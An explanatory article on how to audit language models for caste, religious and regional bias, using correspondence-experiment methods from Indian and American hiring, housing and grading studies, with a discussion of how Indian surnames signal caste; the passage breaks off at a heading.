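# Testing language models for caste, religious and regional bias with matched-pair field-experiment methods

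## Correspondence experiments and what they found about caste in India

A correspondence study is a field experiment that tests for discrimination by sending employers, landlords or other decision makers fictitious written applications that differ in a group signal, usually the applicant's name, and comparing the replies. Economists and sociologists first used the method mainly to study the treatment of ethnic minorities in Britain and the United States, and researchers in India used it from the mid-2000s to study caste and religion. More recently, researchers have begun giving the same kind of application to language models, because some firms now use these models to score job applicants and borrowers.

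A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. The user supplies a prompt, such as a job description, a résumé and an instruction to score the applicant from 1 to 10. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the picks are. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the model's raw score for that token. When T is near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Raising T makes less likely tokens come up more often, so the same résumé can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

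An auditor who finds a caste gap in such scores can compare it with how human recruiters behaved in the Indian field experiments, though the comparison is imperfect.

### How a correspondence study works

Labour surveys cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because an employer sees more of an applicant than a survey records. If two workers with the same degree and experience are paid differently, the gap may reflect something that the employer saw and the researcher did not. In one early approach to this problem, researchers hired a Black and a white tester, matched them on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, trained them for several days, and sent both to apply for the same job.

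The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), describe three problems with sending paired testers in person. Training cannot remove every difference between two people. The testers know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally act out the result they expect. Testers are also expensive, so a study has few pairs, and one badly matched pair can drive its result. Written applications have no manner or accent, and using them removes the risk that a tester's expectations will affect the result.

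Their own design became the model for later work. In 2001 and 2002 they took real job seekers' résumés, altered them so that no one could be identified, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, typically with two résumés from each pool. Within each pool, they randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records, because many respondents did not read them that way. A separate test of whether people read the signal as intended is called a signal check. The researchers measured callbacks, which were telephone calls or e-mails inviting the applicant to interview.

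No employer in this experiment saw a matched pair in the strict sense of two identical applications, since anyone who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice. Random assignment does the matching instead. Over the whole experiment the same résumé sometimes goes out under a white name and sometimes under a Black one, so the résumés behind the two sets of names are equally good on average. The effect of the name is then a simple subtraction:

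callback rate of white names − callback rate of Black names = 9.65% − 6.45% = 3.20 percentage points

Each rate is based on 2,435 résumés. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. No applicant got a callback from 83 percent of the advertisements. The whole gap comes from the roughly one advertisement in eight where the employer treated the two groups differently, usually by favouring white names.

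Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged limits to their experiment. It measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, and it covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, which are just one way people find work. The résumés did not state race, so some employers may have missed the signal in the name, and people with less distinctive names may fare differently. Random assignment identifies the effect of the name, but attributing that effect to race requires a further argument about what employers infer from the name.

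Later American work used the same approach on a larger scale. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) grades individual companies using an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who drew companies from the Fortune 500. For each company, they sampled 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, and tried to send four pairs of applications to every vacancy. They sent about 84,000 applications in total, far more than any Indian experiment.

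### Caste and the official categories

Caste assigns people to ranked groups by birth, and Indians describe it at two levels. The older scheme has four varnas: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (warriors and rulers), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). The scheme excluded other people, who ranked below all four. The upper castes treated them as untouchable and confined them to work such as handling waste and dead animals. The jati matters most in daily life. It is one of thousands of birth communities whose members mostly marry among themselves. Saugato Datta (2007), in *Essays in Development Economics and Political Economy*, points out that people across most of India agree on which groups rank at the top and bottom, but that the middle of the order is vague and varies by region. A surname often reveals a person's jati, but mainly to readers from the same part of the country.

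The state uses a third set of terms. The Scheduled Castes (SC) are the formerly untouchable groups, about 16 percent of the population in the 2001 census. Many of their members call themselves Dalits, and researchers use the two terms largely interchangeably. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous peoples. The Other Backward Classes (OBC) are castes that ranked above the untouchables but had low literacy and few skilled jobs. Everyone else falls into the General category. In *Discrimination by Teachers*, Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani equate General with the first three varnas and OBC with the Shudras. This is roughly accurate, although the official lists name particular castes, not varnas. The gaps between the categories remain wide. In the same paper's survey data, 11 percent of SC adults have entered tertiary education, against 26 percent in the General category. Most of the experiments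 treat Muslims, the largest religious minority, as a separate group, even though many descend from lower-caste converts.

India addresses these gaps through reservation, a system of quotas in public employment, higher education and legislatures. SC and ST quotas date from the constitution of 1950, and in the early 1990s the government reserved a further 27 percent of public-sector jobs for OBCs. Private employers have no quotas to meet and do not have to report the caste of their staff, according to a summary of *Urban Labour Market Discrimination* (Thorat, Attewell and Rizvi, 2009). Researchers who ask Indian technology firms for these figures usually do not get them. Résumé experiments suit India in large part because they need no cooperation from firms.

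Reservation also makes any caste gap in private hiring harder to interpret. An employer may assume that a college admitted an SC graduate with lower marks, and so value the degree less. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer uses a person's group to infer something else, such as skill, and taste-based discrimination when the employer has a preference against the group itself. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from a callback gap alone.

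### The hiring experiments

The economist Sukhadeo Thorat and the sociologist Paul Attewell published the first of the well-known Indian studies in 2007, while the government was threatening private firms with quotas. For a year they collected English-language newspaper advertisements for private-sector jobs that required a university degree but no specialised skill. Johnson (2007) reported in *Discrimination rife in Indian economy* that they sent 4,808 applications to 548 openings at leading Indian and multinational companies. The applicants were all men with recognisably high-caste Hindu, Dalit or Muslim names. The odds of reaching the next stage were about two thirds as high for a Dalit name as for a high-caste name, and about one third as high for a Muslim name.

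The odds of a callback are p / (1 − p), where p is the callback rate, so a ratio of odds is not the same as a ratio of rates. If high-caste names had a callback rate of 10 percent, odds two thirds as large would mean a rate of 6.9 percent for Dalit names, and odds one third as large would mean 3.6 percent for Muslim names. If the high-caste rate were 50 percent, the same ratios would give 40 and 25 percent, which are proportionally much smaller gaps. The Hindu therefore overstated the gap somewhat when it restated the result as six Dalits and three Muslims chosen for every ten upper-caste applicants, and the more common callbacks were, the larger the overstatement. The newspaper also described three applications per job, while the totals come to almost nine.

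Two years later, in *Labor market discrimination in Delhi*, Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues (2009) reported much less discrimination. They randomly assigned caste-linked surnames to 3,160 résumés, sent them to 371 openings in and around Delhi, and analysed software and call-centre jobs separately. For software jobs, they found no evidence of discrimination against SC, ST or OBC applicants. For call-centre jobs, applicants with upper-caste names did better than those with OBC names and, by a smaller margin, those with SC names. Muslim applicants did no worse than upper-caste Hindus in either type of job.

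Datta's thesis contains an earlier version of the study, with 319 openings, and describes its design. The team took SC and ST surnames from candidates for reserved parliamentary seats and applicants for reserved college places. They rotated one set of common Hindu first names across all the Hindu groups, so that only the surname indicated caste. Each combination of group and gender had its own mobile phone. Because few Indian recruiters left messages, research assistants logged missed calls and rang back to find out which firm had called.

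In that version the average callback rate was about 5 percent for software and 18 percent for call centres. Upper-caste applicants to call centres got two callbacks for roughly every 7 jobs, SC or ST applicants two for every 12, and OBC applicants two for every 14. The gap between upper-caste and OBC applicants was 12.9 percentage points. But only 54 of the 319 openings were at call centres, and the team had not sent OBC applications to all of those. Of the firms that received both upper-caste and OBC applications, 29 percent favoured upper-caste names and 6.45 percent favoured OBC names, which is consistent with nine and two firms out of 31. Datta tested the two shares as if they came from separate samples and got a p-value of 0.02. An exact test on the eleven firms that treated the groups differently gives about 0.07. It is plausible that call centres favoured upper-caste applicants, but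 the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Zahra Siddique's *Caste Based Discrimination* (2008) found a gap between these extremes. On average, a low-caste applicant to private firms had to send 20 percent more résumés than a high-caste applicant to get the same number of callbacks. The gap was particularly large when the recruiter was male or Hindu. Smaller firms favoured high-caste applicants and larger firms favoured low-caste ones, which Siddique links to large companies' public promises to hire from disadvantaged castes. If the caste gap came only from guesses about skill, we would not expect it to depend so much on who was hiring, and Siddique concludes that statistical discrimination cannot be the whole explanation. The 2008 text calls the work an audit study and the 2011 version calls it a correspondence study, as the literature often uses these terms loosely.

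In a more recent experiment on religion and women, the LedBy Foundation, which promotes the employment of Indian Muslim women, answered 1,000 entry-level job advertisements with two equivalent résumés, one from "Habiba Ali" and one from "Priyanka Sharma". According to The Quint, the Muslim name received 103 positive replies and the Hindu name 208. Business Standard gives a net discrimination rate of 47.1 percent. This rate is usually the difference in replies divided by the number of employers who answered at least one applicant. On that definition, about 120 employers replied only to Sharma and about 15 only to Ali, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Because the experiment used only one name for each group, it cannot separate the response to Muslim women from the response to this particular name. Sharma is also an upper-caste surname, so the comparison group is narrower than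 "Hindu women".

### Landlords, teachers and patients

The pattern was different again in experiments outside hiring. Datta and Pathania (2016), in *For whom does the phone (not) ring?*, wrote to the owners of 170 rental properties in the Delhi region through a property website. Landlords contacted upper-caste Hindu applicants with probability 0.35 and Muslim applicants with probability 0.22. The gap widened by another 20 percentage points for one-bedroom homes. Muslim landlords were no more likely than others to answer Muslim applicants. The researchers found no clear penalty for Scheduled Caste or OBC applicants, but they could not link every call to a listing, and they warn that their estimates may understate the true gaps. An earlier study of the same market, conducted face-to-face and by telephone, found unequal treatment of Scheduled Castes as well as Muslims.

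Ramachandran and colleagues applied the method to teachers' marking. They asked 1,733 teachers in three northern states to each mark two short paragraphs by one fifth-grade pupil, a Hindi one about the tiger and an English one about the pupil's family. The pupil's first name was always the same, but the surname was either SC or General. The paragraphs had either no mistakes or a mistake in every sentence. Each teacher saw only one of the four combinations, so no teacher could compare the two surnames.

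The paper summarises the result as a grade 0.29 standard deviations lower for an exam of equal quality under a lower-caste surname. The regression behind that figure is more particular:

grade = α + β₁·weak + β₂·SC + β₃·(SC × weak) + controls

Among the 808 teachers in the control group, β₁ was −0.54, β₂ was +0.16 and β₃ was −0.29. An SC surname therefore raised the grade on a faultless exam by 0.16 standard deviations and lowered it on a weak exam by about 0.12 (the sum of β₂ and β₃). The headline 0.29 is the difference between these two effects, not the grade gap between two pupils who hand in the same weak exam. An average over both kinds of exam would show almost no caste effect.

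The swing was twice as large among upper-caste teachers (β₃ = −0.57). It was also larger among teachers who gave up more money to oppose SC cooks preparing school meals (−0.50, against −0.11 among the rest). A second group of teachers first watched two short animations in which a surgeon faces discrimination, one about race and one about caste. In that group β₃ was practically zero, so the effect, though real, is not very stable.

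In an older grading experiment, *Discrimination in Grading* (Hanna and Linden, 2012), exam cover sheets showed randomly assigned ages, genders and castes. Exams labelled lower-caste scored only 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations below those labelled high-caste. The working paper, *Measuring Discrimination in Education* (Hanna and Linden, 2010), traced the difference to low-caste teachers; higher-caste teachers did not appear to discriminate. This is nearly the reverse of the later finding, and it comes from a study of only 120 teachers.

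*Determining the Extent of Statistical Discrimination* studied patients instead of employers. It asked Indian patients to rank physicians who differed in caste and years of experience, and concluded that between 47 and 80 percent of the patients discriminated statistically. The wide range suggests that motives are hard to measure, even with a design built for the purpose.

### Why the results differ

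Putting the hiring and housing results on the same scale removes some of the disagreement. The table shows how many callbacks an upper-caste Hindu name received for each callback to the comparison name. For Thorat and Attewell, the odds give only an upper limit on this number.

| Experiment | Comparison name | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Thorat and colleagues, graduate jobs | Dalit men | at most 1.5 |
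| Thorat and colleagues, graduate jobs | Muslim men | at most 3 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, software | SC, ST, OBC | no detectable gap |
| Datta, call centres | OBC | 1.9 |
| Siddique, private firms | Low-caste | 1.2 |
| The Quint on LedBy, entry-level jobs | Muslim woman | 2.0 |
| Datta and Pathania, rented housing | Muslim men | 1.6 |

The type of job explains part of the remaining difference. In Datta's sample, 41 percent of the software advertisements asked for an engineering degree, which leaves employers less to guess about a candidate. Call centres wanted fluent, unaccented English and a good telephone manner. A résumé shows little of either, so recruiters may infer them from social background. Thorat and Attewell chose jobs that required no specialised skills, so their openings resemble the call-centre jobs more than the software jobs. Interviews with hiring managers at 25 large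 firms in New Delhi, described in The Hindu, fit this explanation. All the managers said they hired on merit, and all called family background critical in judging a candidate.

The same account explains the results on religion poorly. Thorat and Attewell found their largest penalty for Muslims, LedBy found that a Muslim woman's name halved the replies, and applications to Delhi call centres showed almost no difference. Datta estimated that the Muslim gap observed there would need 5,900 more jobs to reach statistical significance. But the sample had only 54 jobs, so the study could have missed a fairly large true gap.

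Employer size does not explain the differences between the studies either. Siddique found that large firms lean towards low-caste applicants, but the leading companies in Thorat and Attewell's sample showed a good deal of discrimination against Dalits. The choice of names may matter more. The Delhi team used only North Indian surnames because a small survey had shown that people in Delhi could not tell caste from Gujarati or Maharashtrian surnames. Even among the northern names, not everyone recognised the SC surnames. When recruiters do not recognise an applicant's caste, the measured gap shrinks regardless of their views on caste. Gender may matter too, since Thorat and Attewell invented only male applicants and LedBy invented only female ones. In Datta's call-centre sample, the SC gap came entirely from male applicants and the OBC gap was wider among women, though these subgroups were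 too small to support firm conclusions.

The main caste experiments in hiring are also old. They date from before 2012, and India's labour market has changed a great deal since. A more recent registered trial, *Smile Inequality*, is due to end in June 2026. It is designed to study how visible oral health interacts with caste and gender in entry-level hiring in urban India, but its main subject is oral health.

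These experiments give no single human figure against which to compare a language model. A model that favoured upper-caste names by a ratio of 1.2 would be about as biased as Siddique's average employer, more biased than the Delhi software firms and less biased than the Delhi call centres. An auditor who claims that a model is less biased than Indian recruiters therefore needs to specify which recruiters, for which jobs, and against which group. The comparison is harder when the model returns a score, because a score is more like a grade than a callback, and in the largest grading experiment the direction of the caste effect depended on the quality of the work.

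## Replacing the employer with a language model

To audit a language model, a researcher uses a program to send it the fictitious applications of a correspondence study, and the model's answer replaces the employer's callback. This solves some practical problems of the field experiments but creates new ones.

### From résumé to score

The auditor starts with real or synthetic base résumés that reveal nothing about the group under test. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications that teachers had sent to a Texas school district. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 12 invented résumés from a public test set released in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026).

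The auditor also needs a list of names for each group, for example common upper-caste surnames and common SC surnames. They put a name on each résumé and pair it with a job description. The prompt contains the instructions and the response format, which can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two applicants, or a ranking. The program opens a new conversation for every combination of résumé and name, so that earlier applications cannot influence the answer, and records the reply.

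Two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name are a matched pair in the strict sense. The change in the score between them is the decision effect for that résumé, and the audit estimates its average:

gap(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ [s(rᵢ, A) − s(rᵢ, B)]

Here N is the number of base résumés, and s(rᵢ, A) is the score that résumé i receives under name A. At a temperature above zero, s stands for the average over many runs. If each group has several names, the auditor averages over those as well. A small example with three résumés:

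| Résumé | Score under name A | Score under name B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 2 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 77 | 3 |

The gap is (2 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 points in favour of name A.

The scores of the three résumés differ by up to 15 points, far more than the effect of the name. If the auditor had sent résumés 1 and 2 only under name A, and résumé 3 only under name B, the averages would have been 68.5 and 77, and name B would have seemed to have an 8.5-point advantage. In a field experiment, random assignment evens out such differences only over many applications, but subtracting within each pair removes them immediately.

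Effects that run in opposite directions can still cancel out in an average. If a surname adds three points to strong résumés and takes three points from weak ones, a sample with equal numbers of each shows no average gap. The marks that the Indian teachers gave identical exams under two surnames came close to this pattern, so it makes sense to report the gap separately for strong and weak résumés.

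The same formula works for yes-or-no answers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the gap is the difference between two callback rates, as in the field experiments.

### What becomes easier

Human employers would spot a repeated résumé, so Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), randomised the schools, work histories and layouts of their applications and left a day or two between pairs. A model called through an API retains nothing between conversations, so the auditor can submit the same résumé under two names and get both answers from the same model. The auditor can therefore measure the effect of the name on each résumé, whereas a field experiment can measure only the average effect.

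Testing a language model also deceives nobody, whereas field experiments take up recruiters' time with applicants who do not exist. Field experiments are slow, too. The one by Kline and colleagues took 13 months of fieldwork. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) made 121,600 requests to each model they tested in *Monocultural Biases*, and their whole final run took about 24 hours on a single processor.

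Because model requests cost little, the auditor can put every name on every résumé. Vohra and Ravikiran combined each of their 12 résumés with each of 40 full names to get 480 applications, so each racial group appeared on each résumé equally often. In a side test of reworded instructions, they paired each résumé with only some of the names, and the résumés with Black names happened to be weaker, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared the groups on the same résumés, the penalty attributable to the rewording was 0.01 points.

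### What the auditor loses

An employer who calls an applicant commits time to meeting them, but a model's yes leads to no interview. A model's rate of yes answers is also fairly arbitrary. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same applications, and the share of yes answers ranged from 13 to 91 percent. The employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues contacted 24 percent of applicants.

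When the model gives scores, the consequences depend on how the employer uses them. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 71, the first applicant in the example above misses an interview because of name B. With a cutoff of 75, the name doesn't change who gets an interview, although the gap is still 1.67 points.

Replacing many employers with one language model also means the auditor can no longer measure how discrimination varies between employers. Kline and colleagues found that Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Adding résumés to an audit of one model makes the estimate for that model more precise but does not show how much other models discriminate.

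Strictly, the audit covers only one combination of model version, prompt and settings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models that showed almost no bias with a simple hiring prompt. When they added company details or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

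The result may also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to make investment decisions about start-ups and repeated the test a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

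A single model can matter more than a single employer, however, if many firms use it or a similar one. An applicant who meets a biased recruiter can try another company, but this helps less when every company's software reacts the same way. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They had each model choose between pairs of candidates, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten chose that candidate less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Most of the increase probably came from better agreement about qualifications, but the rate for individual demographic groups ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent and was highest for older applicants.

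### Two American audits as templates

Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 teaching applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They first compared the scores of the real applicants by race and gender. The results were imprecise, and the comparison could not separate bias in the model from real differences between applicants. Labour surveys have the same difficulty with employers.

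The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They took the names from North Carolina's voter file. Changing the name alone would have left contradictions in the text, so they also changed titles and pronouns, removed mentions of husbands and wives, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random.

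The researchers gave the models the job requirements, the résumé and the interview transcript, and asked for a written summary of the candidate's qualifications and several ratings, including an overall hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. They separately asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, to check that the materials signaled the intended group. In most cases the answers matched that group more than 90 percent of the time. The main exceptions were weaker models that refused or gave unusable answers.

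All eight models were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and newer ones have since replaced them. They generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The researchers tested only GPT-3.5 further, and the pattern held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, added a reminder of anti-discrimination rules, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. A later summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, gives the number of models as 11 and warns against treating the reversal of the usual pattern as a fix for unfairness.

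Gaebler and colleagues also found that models could often infer an applicant's race and gender from applications without names or pronouns. A model could therefore pass an audit that changes only names and still penalise a group based on other details. A résumé without a surname may likewise reveal caste through the applicant's college, home district or reserved-category scholarship.

The audit by Gao and colleagues follows the experiment of Kline, Rose and Walters more closely. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings, matched to the same distribution of large companies, and created four Black-white pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. With the temperature set to zero, they prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone screen.

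For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the answer depended on the name in 1,396 pairs. In 953 of these only the white name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The other 22,628 pairs add nothing to the gap, which is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

Gao and colleagues describe this gap as larger than the human one, which they put at 1.6 points, but it is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result. The model's gap is also much smaller in relative terms. GPT-3.5-turbo returned a yes for about 92 percent of white names and 90 percent of Black names, so a Black name lowered the chance of a yes by about 2 percent. The human employers were much more selective, and their gap was 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names.

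None of the 13 models released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models, and the other four had no clear gap. The table shows six of the 14 models. Positive numbers mean an advantage for white names.

| Model | Release | Share of yes answers | Gap in points | 95% interval |
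|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

Gender bias changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points.

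GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but its gap was near zero because the differences favored each group almost equally often. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names, and some may be randomness, which a temperature of zero does not fully remove.

### Did the direction of bias change?

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between older and newer models. The evidence that newer models do not favour white names in this kind of test is fairly strong, but the evidence about older models is weaker, because they tested only one model from before 2024 and other audits of that generation had mixed results.

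An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five older models to write an e-mail telling a named applicant the outcome of an application. The prompt did not specify the outcome. Acceptance rates for the most and least accepted groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men usually had the lowest acceptance rate, but Black women were above average in three of the five models, and the order of the groups changed with the wording and the stated qualifications.

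All three audits tested GPT-3.5, and they got different results. The model slightly favoured minority applicants when it rated teachers, favoured white applicants when it answered yes or no, and accepted Hispanic women most often and Hispanic men least often when it wrote e-mails. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but the difference in tasks probably explains some of the disagreement. Calling GPT-3.5 simply "pro-white" would therefore be a mistake, and claims that a model is for or against a caste need the same caution.

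Results for newer models are more consistent, and the effects are small. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026 in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on a 1-to-5 scale, and the rates of yes answers were practically equal. Morla and colleagues found small differences in hiring scores under four combinations of model and prompt, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The ten models that Bone and colleagues tested also tended to prefer Black and female candidates, though by varying amounts.

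Post-training is the usual explanation for the change. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias may have overshot. Bone and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing each model before and after post-training. On average, post-training moved callbacks towards Black candidates by about 1.5 percentage points. But nearly all of this change came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, which penalised Black candidates by around 7 points before post-training and by almost none afterwards. Without these two, the average shift was close to zero. Post-training can evidently remove a large racial gap, but it does not seem to push models in general towards minority applicants. It also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants.

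The American results therefore give no reliable prediction for caste. If developers reduced racial gaps by training on examples about race, only audits with Indian names can show whether the effect extends to Indian surnames. The design is easy to adapt to other groups. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) applied it to surnames associated with Chile's elite, using 192 synthetic profiles for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The main measure was again the average difference in score between two names on the same profile. In five of eight models, that difference was reliably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations, a margin fixed in advance.

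### From a score gap to discrimination

Suppose a model scores the same résumés 1.67 points higher under an upper-caste surname than under an SC surname. Before an auditor can call this caste discrimination, five premises have to hold:

1. The model reads the signal. It must connect each surname with the caste that the auditor has in mind, because otherwise the test compares two names and says nothing about caste.
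2. The signal carries nothing else that matters. A surname can also suggest wealth, religion or region, and the model may be reacting to one of these.
3. The response format captures the decision. A gap in scores must correspond to the choice that the employer makes with the model's help, and both the form of the question and the order of the applicants can change the result.
4. The gap exceeds noise. It must be larger than the differences that appear when the auditor repeats the same prompt or changes an irrelevant detail.
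5. The test resembles real use. The résumés, the prompt and the model version must be close enough to those of an actual employer for the result to carry over.

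## Whether a name tells a model someone's caste, religion or region

An audit that swaps surnames measures caste discrimination only if the model connects those surnames with caste. People often don't make this connection, as researchers in the Delhi hiring experiment found with surnames from western India. A language model may do better because its training text comes from all over India, but many Indian names contain little information about caste.

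### Estimating caste from a surname

The best figures come from the Socio-Economic and Caste Census (SECC) of 2011, in which heads of household reported their full name and caste. The government has not officially released the records, but researchers have extracted a large part of them. appeler's *Outkast*, a free software package from an open-source project for analysing names, uses about 93.4 million of these records. The user enters a surname, a state and a birth year, and the package returns the share of matching people who reported each category. For the Scheduled Castes this is

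share_SC = (SC people with that surname, state and birth year) / (all people with that surname, state and birth year)

Laohaprapanon and Sood presented an older release of *outkast* as a way to "estimate caste by last name, year, and state". In the August 2026 version, they warn against this use, because the share of people with a surname who belong to a caste describes a group and cannot establish any one person's caste. The warning applies less to an auditor who picks surnames for invented applicants, because the auditor is not labelling real people.

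The table has only three categories, SC, ST and "other", and "other" includes both Brahmins and OBCs, so an auditor cannot use it to find OBC surnames or to confirm that a control surname belongs to the General category. Researchers often use matrimonial websites for that, because users state their own caste there. O'Brochta and Parikh, in *Determining Politicians' Electorally-Relevant Caste Membership*, describe one such dataset with six million names, and warn that people looking for a spouse may report whichever caste is most desirable. The table also leaves out every combination of surname, state and birth year with fewer than 100 records. This removes 92 percent of the combinations but only about 17 percent of the people, so an auditor will find the common surnames and miss most of the rare ones.

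The auditor then has to choose what share of a surname's bearers must be SC for it to count as an SC surname. A high cut-off gives a clear signal but leaves few names, and many of these are the names of SC communities, such as Chamar. Lowering the cut-off adds more ordinary names, but they are weaker signals of caste.

*Caste Aside?*, by Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, studies the High Court in Patna, the capital of Bihar. It flags a name as caste-neutral if at least 15 percent of the people who have it reported a different status from the rest. About 23 percent of the 22.4 million Bihar households in the SECC data had such a name. The exact cutoff can change how a name is classified. About 88 percent of Kumars fall under "other" and about 12 percent are SC, so Kumar narrowly fails the 15 percent rule. The researchers still put it on their list of 16 caste-neutral names, which they based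 partly on qualitative research, because people in Bihar widely regard it as neutral.

The classifier assigned the right category to 87 percent of the households held back for testing. But SC and ST people make up about 21 percent of Bihar's population, so labeling every household "other" would be right nearly 79 percent of the time.

The list also includes Mishra, which many Indians would read as a Brahmin name. A census share is only a starting point for choosing names, because it shows who has a surname and not what a reader infers from it, which is what an audit depends on.

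### Where the link between name and caste breaks

Spelling causes the simplest failures. Bhupatiraju and colleagues list half a dozen spellings of Chaudhary, including Chowdhury, Choudhary and Chodhry. Outkast matches only surnames in Latin letters and does not transliterate, so it misses any spelling that is not in its table.

Many Indian names have no surname. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of former president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, whose name contains the names of ancestors. His initials stand for Avul Pakir Jainulabdeen. A woman's name may contain her father's. Name order also varies, so Jolly Abraham in one state would be Abraham Jolly in another. A program that looks up the last word of such names may look up a given name. Many people in South India write an initial for their father's name before their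 own, so a realistic résumé from there may show no caste surname.

O'Brochta and Parikh note that a clear link between surname and caste in one area often does not hold elsewhere.

Some people choose names that hide their caste. Of roughly a million petitioners at the Patna High Court between 2009 and 2019, half had caste-neutral names, and only 12 percent had names that the classifier assigned to the SC category. Caste-neutral names were also common among respondents (57 percent), judges (53 percent) and lawyers (around 60 percent). These names appear to be fairly recent. In records of more than 100,000 people from the British Indian army in 1912, Bhupatiraju and colleagues found only 65 with names such as Kumar or Sinha. In Bihar today, some people use a neutral surname at school and work and keep a traditional one for private life. Neutral names are most common in and around Patna, where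 we expect more of the formal jobs to be.

In *Changing Names, Unchanging Caste, and the Law in India*, the legal scholar Ashna Singh (2026) describes people who went to court for the same purpose. In a 2023 case, two brothers from a Scheduled Caste wanted their school certificates to give their father's surname as Nayak instead of Mochi, which indicates leatherwork. The school board argued that changing the surname would mean changing their caste, but the Delhi High Court allowed the change. Another man asked to drop the surname Harijan, Gandhi's term for the untouchable castes. Many Dalits never had a surname and use only a first name.

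New names do not always stay neutral. Members of the Chamar caste in northern India began to call themselves Ravidas or Jatav, but Singh notes that such reformed names have since become signs of low caste. A model trained on text from several decades may have seen the same name used both neutrally and as a sign of low caste.

These habits limit what a surname audit can show. If the auditor uses only strongly marked SC surnames, the result may not apply to an SC applicant named Kumar. A caste-neutral name is also an imperfect control, because people in Bihar know that many Kumars adopted the name to conceal an SC or OBC background, and a model may have learned the same association.

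### How well people read caste

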